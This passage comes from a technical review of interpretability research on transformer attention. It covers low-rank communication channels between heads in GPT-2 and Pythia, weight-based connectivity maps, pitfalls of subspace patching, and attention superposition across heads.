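summed over all pairs of directions. A random direction in d dimensions has squared cosines with d perpendicular axes that sum to 1, so its squared cosine with any one of them averages 1/d. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that the expected C² under a random rotation is therefore exactly 1/d, whatever the strengths are. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the IOI study.) For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, chance corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

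A score computed on whole matrices can easily miss a narrow channel. Suppose each head has 64 directions of equal strength, one shared by both heads and the rest random. C is then about 0.039, barely above chance, although the shared direction passes perfectly from one head to the other. If the remaining directions are perpendicular instead of random, C falls to 1/64, or about 0.016, which is below chance. Scoring the earlier head's 64 rank-one pieces separately reveals the channel in both cases, because the shared piece scores 0.125.

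### One- and two-dimensional channels in the IOI circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads that interact in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They therefore took the SVD of the earlier head's OV matrix and scored each rank-one piece against the later head. The third-strongest piece of S-inhibition head 8.6 (labeled 8.6.2, counting from zero) had a score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The other S-inhibition heads also had a dominant piece for query composition. Two pieces of duplicate token head 3.0 stood out for value composition with the S-inhibition heads.

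To test whether the model uses these channels, the group set one singular value at a time to zero and rebuilt the head's weights. They measured an inhibition score, defined as head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the piece with the highest composition score from one S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 made little difference. When they kept only that piece in each S-inhibition head, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept each head's strongest singular direction instead. Four directions out of 256 preserved a little under half of the effect, and the rest presumably depends on directions that the composition score didn't single out.

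Merullo and colleagues also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one writing direction. Moving the output one way along this line made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and pieces with other functions did not have this effect. The channel therefore carries the position signal that the original IOI study had detected only in the S-inhibition heads as a group. In the two-dimensional value channel, adding or removing the duplicate signal at one of the names also changed which name 9.9 avoided.

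Attention is only an intermediate result, so the group also swapped the channel's contents between pairs of minimally different sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1% on the same measures. Intervening on a subspace can produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use, but the channel's directions came from the weights, not from a search for the largest effect.

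For key composition, none of the rank-one pieces of previous token head 4.11 stood out in its connection to induction head 5.5. This may be because the message is larger. Whether to avoid the first or the second name is a binary choice, which a single direction can encode. An induction head depends on which of roughly 50,000 tokens came before a position, and that information probably takes many directions. If so, information does pass between the two heads, but through a channel that doesn't reduce to one or two rank-one pieces.

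The S-inhibition channel is also useful outside IOI. On web text, these heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the next word should not repeat an earlier one. Merullo and colleagues built a test in which the prompt names a set of objects, then names all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They varied the outputs of three S-inhibition pieces together and recorded where head 9.9 attended. In different regions of this three-dimensional space, the head attended to different positions in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up, which may help explain why the model does worse on longer lists.

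Setting the three pieces to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that head 9.9 responds to the channel when the channel contains the right position, and that the model often fails to put that position there. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the method can't improve the model in practice.

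A high composition score doesn't guarantee that a channel matters for a particular task. Among heads before layer 9, head 8.3 has the piece with the highest composition score for head 9.9, but removing that piece changed the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to respond to plausible continuations. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier "book", compared with 5% for nouns that didn't suit the verb. On web text, adding the piece's output raised 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 attended to, but inconsistently, and only from 9% to 12% on average.

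### Finding the directions a head uses on a given prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from an input instead of comparing weights alone. Their method splits the QK matrix of the later head. If σ_k, u_k and v_k are the strength and the two singular vectors of its k-th piece, the attention score between positions i and j is

Σ (x_iᵀu_k) σ_k (v_kᵀx_j)

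which gives 64 contributions for each pair of tokens. (They add a constant 1 to each token vector so that the formula includes the head's bias terms.) A piece contributes only if the query token has a component along u_k and the key token has one along v_k.

They then classify the largest group of contributions that sums to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For example, if the contributions are 10, 8, 3, 1, −2 and −5, the noise is 3, 1, −2 and −5, which sum to −3. The signal is 10 and 8, which sum to 18, close to the full score of 15. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually came from 20 or fewer pieces of the matrix, and often from only two or three. These were not necessarily the matrix's strongest pieces, so the sparsity does not come from low rank in the weights.

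Franco and Crovella next find which earlier heads wrote the signal. They project each earlier head's output onto the signal directions, weight each direction by the square root of its strength, and add up the results. They keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total contribution. If one of these heads gives more than half of its attention to a single token, they repeat the procedure for that head. The whole method takes one run of the model per prompt and uses no altered sentences for comparison.

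A small number of pieces is weaker evidence than it appears, because this rule produces short lists even from noise. If 64 contributions were drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on zero, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would keep only about four or five. Recurrence of the same pieces across prompts is better evidence. Over 256 IOI prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used the same six or so pieces when it attended strongly to a token. Previous token head 4.11 mostly used one piece. Duplicate token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many directions.

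Restricting the analysis to signal directions also made the known circuit easier to find. Many heads in the middle layers seemed to contribute to name mover 10.0 when the analysis used all 64 directions, but head 8.6 stood out when it used only the signal directions. The researchers traced the circuit back from the three name movers and kept the most frequent connections. Of the heads in this trace, 52% belonged to the original IOI circuit, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the other heads may be errors, but a few were active too often to dismiss, including head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds into both 4.11 and 8.6.

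Franco and Crovella checked individual connections by subtracting the signal from an earlier head's output or adding it a second time. Almost every subtraction they tested lowered the logit difference between the two names, and additions generally raised it. The edits were small. When they changed only the later head's input, its cosine similarity with the original was usually above 0.999. As a control, they edited directions chosen at random from those their rule had classified as noise. The total contribution of the noise directions to the attention score is zero or negative, so a weaker effect on the head's attention was almost guaranteed, and the effect on the model's final answer is more informative.

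### Circuits for single prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach into ACC++, which also covers MLP layers and token embeddings. ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction of the later head's QK matrix as a candidate signal. For a query in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the 108 earlier heads and nine earlier MLP layers alone give 7,488 candidates.

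ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal that raises all scores equally doesn't count. It then removes candidates in order of rank until the attention weight drops below a threshold, and the removed candidates become connections in the circuit. It traces the circuit backwards from the components that directly affect the model's answer. ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, by applying the rotations to the token vectors instead of the QK matrix.

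On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections, down from 205 and 639 with the previous version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single singular direction. The smaller circuits still met the criterion that removing the selected signals stops the head from attending to the token. That criterion identifies signals the head depends on, but it doesn't test whether the thousands of unselected candidates are separable.

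Franco and colleagues also had one language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second model judge whether the description fitted. By their criterion, 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M (a small research model with public training checkpoints) and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is lenient enough that a quite vague description can pass, because the judge only has to accept it significantly more often for the signal's strongest contexts than for random ones.

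Circuits for different IOI prompts fell into clusters. They differed greatly with the order of the two names in GPT-2, and with smaller changes of wording in Pythia. The same heads received different signals in different clusters. Circuits for four languages shared many components but often used language-specific signals, and more closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. Averaging over many prompts would hide these differences. The differences fit the idea that one head contains several low-rank functions, but a head could also receive different signals and perform the same function on each.

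### Maps of whole models

All these methods start from a known circuit or a particular prompt. Two 2026 studies instead compared heads throughout a model using only the weights. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that the composition score gives the most weight to the strongest directions. Their projection kernel ignores strength and compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head can write to with the 64-dimensional subspace that a later head's query, key or value weights can read from.

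The comparison uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already used, and so on until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is

cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The score is 10 if the two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular. For two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small, it would be about 5.3.

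In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was high for the connections from two previous token heads to the main induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score picked out only one of these connections and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the two measures ranked head pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations dropped to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. The 20 connections with the highest projection kernels for queries included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers. For value composition, only one of the top 20 connections joined two heads with known roles.

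A high projection kernel suggests a connection across many dimensions, since a perfect one-dimensional channel adds only 1 to the total. That may be why Yamagiwa and colleagues found strong connections between previous token heads and induction heads, where Merullo's group had found no dominant component. The measure also gives the same weight to a direction that a head barely uses as to its strongest one.

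Wang extends the composition score to all connections between heads, MLP neurons, embeddings and the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 small has 633 million such connections. For each one, Wang computes how many standard deviations its C² lies from the average under random rotation. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance for key composition and 34% were at least two below. For query composition, the shares were 61% and 27%. Value composition showed the reverse pattern, with 25% above and 65% below. Averaged over the three types, 70 to 89% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance in each of the seven models Wang mapped. Before training, only 2 to 3% were that far from chance on either side.

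Training therefore organises the directions that heads read and write, but the census doesn't count channels. A few directions shared by many heads could lift many pairs above chance. A pair far below chance can still have a perfect one-dimensional channel, as the earlier example showed. If the other directions in that example pointed at random, the pair would lie about eight standard deviations above chance. The median among GPT-2 small's above-chance pairs is 15 to 18, so even this perfect channel would not stand out. The main limitation is that the map charts, in Wang's words, "potential connectivity, not traffic".

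Wang identified unusual connections by comparing each head pair with others of the same type and layer distance. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm then grouped the heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads. Head 4.11 had the strongest key composition with each of the five, although Wang had used no information about what the heads do.

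Wang tested this community on in-context copying, using prompts of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The induction gain is the drop in the model's average loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) from the first block to the second. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating all 30 heads in the community removed 94.7% of the gain, while random sets with the same number of heads per layer removed a median of 1.9%. The result was similar in GPT-2 medium. The results are harder to interpret in some other models. The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and in GPT-Neo-125M random sets also removed most of the gain.

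The heads in GPT-2 small's community also seem to compensate for one another, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Ablating head 4.11 alone removed 1.9% of the gain and ablating the other 24 non-induction heads removed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%.

### A two-dimensional subspace that copying depends on

Wang also used the map to look for directions shared by the whole model. The method pools the reading and writing directions of all heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, then finds the ten directions with the highest total coupling. From these it selects the two with the most positional information relative to token information, since induction depends on position. For GPT-2, Wang took the positional information from the weights. Pythia has no position matrix, so Wang estimated one from the model's activity on random tokens.

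Deleting Wang's two directions from the residual stream before every layer removed 82 to 96% of the induction gain in six models. The table gives this percentage, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, for Wang's directions, the two directions along which the model's activity varies most, and two random directions. A rise of 1 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

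| Model | Wang's two directions | Two most active directions | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

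Copying clearly depends on these two directions, but so does much else. If they were a separable induction mechanism, deleting them would leave the output unchanged wherever there is nothing to copy. Ordinary text contains repetition, so losing induction alone should raise the loss somewhat. But in GPT-2 small, the community ablation removed slightly more of the induction gain than deleting the two directions did, and it raised the loss by only 0.51, about a third as much. Most of the damage from deleting the directions therefore seems to come from their other uses, such as carrying positional information that heads outside the community also read.

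The damage is far greater in the Pythia models. Deleting two directions from Pythia-2.8B raises its loss by 9.7, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8. Wang's choice of directions is also not the most selective for that model. Deleting the two main directions of the estimated position matrix removed 87.9% of the induction gain and raised the loss by 6.5.

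## Ways a low-rank explanation can mislead, found in 2023 and 2024

Researchers usually support a low-rank explanation by keeping only a few directions and showing that the model behaves as before, or by changing what a few directions contain and showing that the model's answer changes to match. Two papers from late 2023 showed that both kinds of experiment can succeed even when the explanation is wrong.

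### A simplified head that works only on familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The model had two layers with one attention head each, and represented each position with 32 numbers. Its first head seemed to work out the nesting depth at each position, and its second head seemed to use the depth to find the matching bracket.

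The group tested the model on nesting patterns from the training set but with different bracket types, on new patterns, and on strings with deeper nesting. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets. The model's accuracy was perfect on the familiar patterns, nearly perfect on the new ones, and about 75% on the deeper strings.

They then simplified the second head. They collected its queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, computed the SVD of them all together, and kept only the part of each query and key that lay along the strongest few directions. These directions depend on the sample of strings as well as on the weights. With four of the 32 directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns it deviated considerably from the original, which still made almost no mistakes.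 Replacing each query and key with the center of its cluster led to a similar gap.

The simplified head often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, and whether the depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the queries and keys. The errors suggest that the simplified head kept this feature but lost some of the precision about depth. With eight directions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just outside the training range, where the original model still succeeded.

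A simplification that didn't depend on any sample failed in the opposite direction. The second head normally puts almost all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers made it put all its attention there. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make the original appear to generalize better or worse than it does.

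The gap also appeared in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java and reduced one head at a time. The reduced models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every rank tested. It was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the file. Reducing one head, which behaved like an induction head, from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

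Some changes of data produced no gap. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because other features of human-written code help to predict its brackets. There was also no visible difference when a model had to combine a familiar verb with instructions it had never seen paired with that verb. The models were all small, and the experiments simplified only one part of a model at a time. Friedman and colleagues expected that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gap.

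Computing the SVD on a wider range of data would help if the sample lacked the relevant inputs. It would help less if the model represents a feature weakly even where the feature matters, because an SVD of activity keeps the directions with the most variation. Fine-tuning GPT-3 also relied on directions that were weak in the original weights.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces part of its activity with the activity from another input, the source. If the answer changes to suit the source, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. Subspace patching replaces only the component along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

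x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer through a direction that carries no information about the feature. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, along direction a, is 1 or −1 depending on the feature, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second, along direction b, affects the output but is 0 on every real input. The source is (1,0), the base is (−1,0), and v is (a+b)/√2, or (1,1)/√2. The source has a component of 1/√2 along v and the base has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2·v, which is (1,1):

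(−1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. But patching along a alone or replacing both coordinates gives (1,0), and patching along b alone leaves (−1,0), so none of these patches affects the output. The patch along v works only because it produces an activation that no real input produces. Ablation can mislead in the same way, since deleting the component along v from (1,0) leaves (½,−½), which also changes the output.

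A search for effective directions tends to find mixtures of a and b. If v makes an angle α with a, the patch changes the second coordinate by 2·sin α·cos α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, when v contains equal parts of a and b.

MLP layers have many directions that could form these mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the IOI position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it. Wang's group had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Makelov's group used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the model's answer. They tested the direction on sentences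 with names, objects, places and a template not in the training sentences.

The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often the model then gave the other name. Removal above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The "readable part" of a direction is what remains after subtracting everything that does not affect the output of later weights. At least one later component reads each direction in the residual stream, so there the subtraction covers everything that does not affect the queries of the three name movers.

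| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Like v in the two-dimensional example, the MLP direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, and it loses most of that effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed. The stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal. The S-inhibition heads were also the only components whose output along the stream direction depended on the order of the names, as expected if that direction carries the position signal.

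The group then gave the MLP random weights, scaled to give its output the usual size, and added the effect of patching this random layer to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction that worked better than the one in the trained MLP. Such a direction therefore seems to exist because of the layer's place between the two sets of heads, not because of anything the layer has learned. Using more directions didn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when the group patched the readable and unreadable parts of its directions separately.

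The problem extends to rank-one changes in weights. For every patch along one direction of an MLP activation, some rank-one change to the output matrix has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. ROME edits facts with changes of this kind, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, and the intervention almost completely failed without the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful rank-one edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the original weights contain a rank-one component for that fact.

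### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a component that those weights ignore.

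Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a toy network from the paper by Makelov's group. For an input x, the network computes the hidden numbers (x,0,x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x. Makelov's group regard (0,0,1) as the faithful direction and (1,1,0)/√2 as the illusory one. Patching along either from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. The part of the faithful direction that the output layer reads is (0,0.4,0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this part alone, the output rose only to 1.8, an increase 80% smaller than with the full direction.

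That loss comes from the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line that contains the readable part, which requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length changes the hidden numbers to (1,1.6,1.8) and the output to 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but it removes the loss. The illusory direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one hidden direction, (0,2,1), and the readable part of any effective direction lies along it. The toy network therefore can't settle the argument. Makelov's group also note that rotating its hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP output depends on 768 hidden directions.

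Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small is rarely that close to a tie on IOI. Its average logit difference in these experiments was about 3.3, and removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds of the correct name over the other name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

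The reply's experiments show why the share of switched answers is too strict a measure for a single component. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in one layer-8 head at a time. Each direction switched 0% of answers, even in heads 8.6 and 8.10, which other experiments had identified as sources of the position signal. If several components share a signal, changing only one may not reverse the answer.

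Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov's group trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Training may only have found a direction that produces the source's answer, and that direction would probably not work for other facts. The IOI experiments don't have this weakness.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the layer. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates along (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2 both vary with the feature, and the output depends on their difference, which is zero on real inputs. One could say that the layer takes no part in the task, or that it contains two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first description because the direction also appears with random weights and exact cancellation in every MLP between two communicating heads would be surprising.

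How the output weights are split affects whether the pieces are separable. If the weights are a single piece that reads b, that piece contributes nothing on the input (1,0), so deleting it doesn't change the output. If they are split into two pieces that read a+b and a−b, the pieces contribute ½ and −½, so deleting either one changes the output. Singular directions avoid this problem because every reading direction with a nonzero singular value is perpendicular to every input direction the matrix maps to zero. A method that learns more rank-one pieces than the matrix's rank isn't guaranteed to avoid it, because its pieces can respond to those directions and cancel when summed.

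### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Even the direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' checks may be partly an artifact. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that intervening on it has a larger effect than replacing the whole stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). This could be because other signals in the stream oppose the switch, but DAS also favors directions with larger effects, whether or not the model normally produces those effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those of ordinary inputs. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways while appearing to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

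Evidence on new data is mixed, and much of it concerns heads or whole circuits rather than low-rank pieces. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 270 models trained on strings with one type of bracket. The models' internal representations of familiar strings helped predict which rule they would apply to unfamiliar ones, but the effects of ablation on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that, of two circuits, the one that reproduces a model's output more faithfully can do worse on held-out data. For one discovery method, choosing the more faithful circuit in such pairs lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points when the experimenters replaced the parts missing from the circuit with zeros.

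Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report a more encouraging result. Across tasks that included symbol manipulation and factual recall, internal features with a causal role in the behavior predicted whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar data better than other features did. Merullo and colleagues' S-inhibition channel also remained useful when the researchers moved from IOI to lists of objects, so some low-rank pieces do work outside the task where they were found.

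### Tests for a claim of separability

Friedman and colleagues' result is compatible with separability, which allows different inputs to need different pieces. The directions they removed might be needed only for new patterns and greater depths. But the result shows that a piece unneeded on one sample cannot be assumed to be unneeded everywhere. A researcher who claims separability should therefore have a rule for deciding which pieces an input needs, fix that rule on one kind of text, and apply it to text with a different structure. KL divergence from the original model is a better measure here than accuracy, which could hide a mismatch like that of the simplified head that outperformed the original on deep brackets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds a check on the parts themselves by repeating the search on shifted data to see whether it finds the same structure.

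Researchers should also compare an intervention on a piece with the same intervention on the whole component. If the piece has the larger effect, they need to find what opposes it on ordinary inputs. The MLP experiment showed that random weights are a useful control for learned directions. This control matters even more for flexible methods, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps could match a proposed algorithm almost perfectly to any of the models tested, including models that could not do the task.

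Tests have to cover combinations of pieces. Adversarial ablation searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Finding a damaging combination refutes separability, but it doesn't show that the model uses those pieces on ordinary inputs, because removing them can create activations that no real input would produce.

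## Attention functions spread over several heads, 2023 to 2026

Splitting an attention head into smaller pieces cannot isolate a function that the head shares with other heads, because no piece of a single head performs the whole function. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic and Fudan University have gathered evidence that many attention functions are smaller than a head and also spread over several heads. They call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features in the residual stream.

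### A toy task that one head cannot do

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the idea with skip-trigrams. The skip-trigram [A]…[B] → [C] predicts C when the current token is B and A occurred anywhere earlier. The team trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. In the difficult sets, the rules share their earlier token, as in [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5].

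A head that attends from B back to A adds a·W_OV x_A to the residual stream, where a is the attention weight. The current token B can change a but not the vector W_OV x_A. For a given A, one head can therefore only scale a fixed set of logits, so it can't favor 4 when B is 1 and 5 when B is 2. When the data contained more of these incompatible rules than the model had heads, the trained models stored each rule across at least two heads.

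A small example shows how two heads could implement three rules. Suppose the rules are [0]…[1] → [4], [0]…[2] → [5] and [0]…[3] → [6]. When the first head attends to 0, it adds 3 to the logit of token 4 and 2 to that of token 6. When the second head attends to 0, it adds 3 to the logit of token 5 and 2 to that of token 6. If the current token is 1, only the first head attends to 0, and token 4 has the highest logit. If it is 2, only the second head does, and token 5 has the highest. If it is 3, both heads do, and token 6 gets 4, while tokens 4 and 5 get 3 each. There is some interference, because token 6 also gets 2 when the current token is 1 or 2.

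Each OV matrix in this example has rank one, so an SVD of either matrix gives a single component, and neither component is the rule for token 6. A researcher who studied only the first head would conclude that it predicts 4 after 0 and would regard its activity on the third rule as a mistake. The Anthropic team drew the same lesson from its trained models and advised caution about studying heads in isolation.

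Two months later, the team partly withdrew its interpretation. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can implement many of these rules without interference. One head attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit that would be right if 0 had occurred, so it raises 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. The other head attends to 0 if 0 is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output, cancelling it. Trained models didn't separate the roles this cleanly, since each head implemented some of the rules, but the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description.

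*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* drew a similar objection. In its task, the model had to attend to two earlier tokens and give the answer assigned to that pair. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other used the reverse order. When the text contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3. It did this only when 2 was absent, so it raised the answers for all pairs containing 3 except (3,2). The second head attended to 4, which it did only when 1 was absent, so it raised the answers for all pairs containing 4 except (4,1). The answer for (3,4) was the only one that both heads raised. A commenter argued that a model can spread an algorithm over its heads without holding more functions than it has room for. One author largely agreed and confirmed that a single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task.

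The objection is about the word "superposition". A decomposition that treats one head at a time still fails, because in all of these models the answer depends on the combined output of two heads.

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024, is closer to the original idea. The team generated five attention functions with random attention patterns and random OV weights, then trained a model to mix them into two heads while reproducing their joint output. When both the patterns and the OV weights were sparse, the five functions formed a regular geometry across the two heads, much as features do in toy models of superposition. With dense OV weights, the team mostly saw no sign of this. The result shows that two heads can hold five functions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an arrangement, because the model received the five attention patterns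 as input and only had to learn the mixture.

### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described their attempts on language models, the harder test, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), an informal Anthropic update whose results they call preliminary. They first trained an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer. It receives the same input, and training reduces the squared difference between the two layers' outputs. A penalty keeps each new head's QK and OV matrices close to low rank, and each head counts as one attention function.

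The penalty has to split unrelated functions without breaking up a function that needs many directions. The team settled on

(‖W_QK‖\* · ‖W_OV‖\*)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take β = ¾ and give every direction strength 1. A head that holds four unrelated skip-trigrams has rank 4 in both matrices and costs (4·4)^¾ = 8. Four heads with one skip-trigram each cost 1 apiece, or 4 together, so training favors the split. An induction head is different, because everything it copies depends on the same match. If it matches along four directions and copies along four, it also costs 8. Dividing it into four heads that copy one direction each means repeating the whole match in every head, which costs 4·4^¾, or about 11.3. Training therefore favors keeping it whole.

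The replacement layer learned heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their best guess was poor optimization. Scaling to large numbers of heads was difficult, the loss had many adjustable settings, and they had no clear measure of which version was better. They still thought the approach could probably work, but they put it aside for simpler experiments that each isolated one question.

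In one of these experiments, on where heads attend, the team learned pairs of features for each head, one read from the query and one from the key, and multiplied the two to get a contribution to the attention score. Each pair is a rank-one piece of the QK computation. The team struggled to reproduce the attention patterns with a normalized error of about 0.25 or less while keeping the number of active features far below the head dimension. About a thousand induction features, some as specific as induction on surnames, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one pieces may be unable to explain attention patterns, and moved on to features of higher rank. This is consistent with Franco and Crovella's short lists of QK pieces, because each list had to account for only one large attention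 weight on one prompt, while these features had to reproduce whole patterns. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published another Anthropic method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

### Multitoken transcoders

To find out whether functions are spread over heads, Jermyn and colleagues left the attention patterns as they were and learned only what moves along them. Their multitoken transcoder has three parts. An encoder turns the stream at each source position j into many features, of which few are active. Each feature k has a list of weights c_kh, one for every head h in the original layer, which combine the heads' patterns into a pattern for that feature. Its activity at position i is

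Σ_h c_kh Σ_j A^h_ij f_k(x_j)

where A^h_ij is head h's attention from i to j and f_k(x_j) is the feature's activity at the source. A decoder then writes one direction per feature into the stream at position i. The feature has rank one in what it copies, but can use any mixture of heads to move it.

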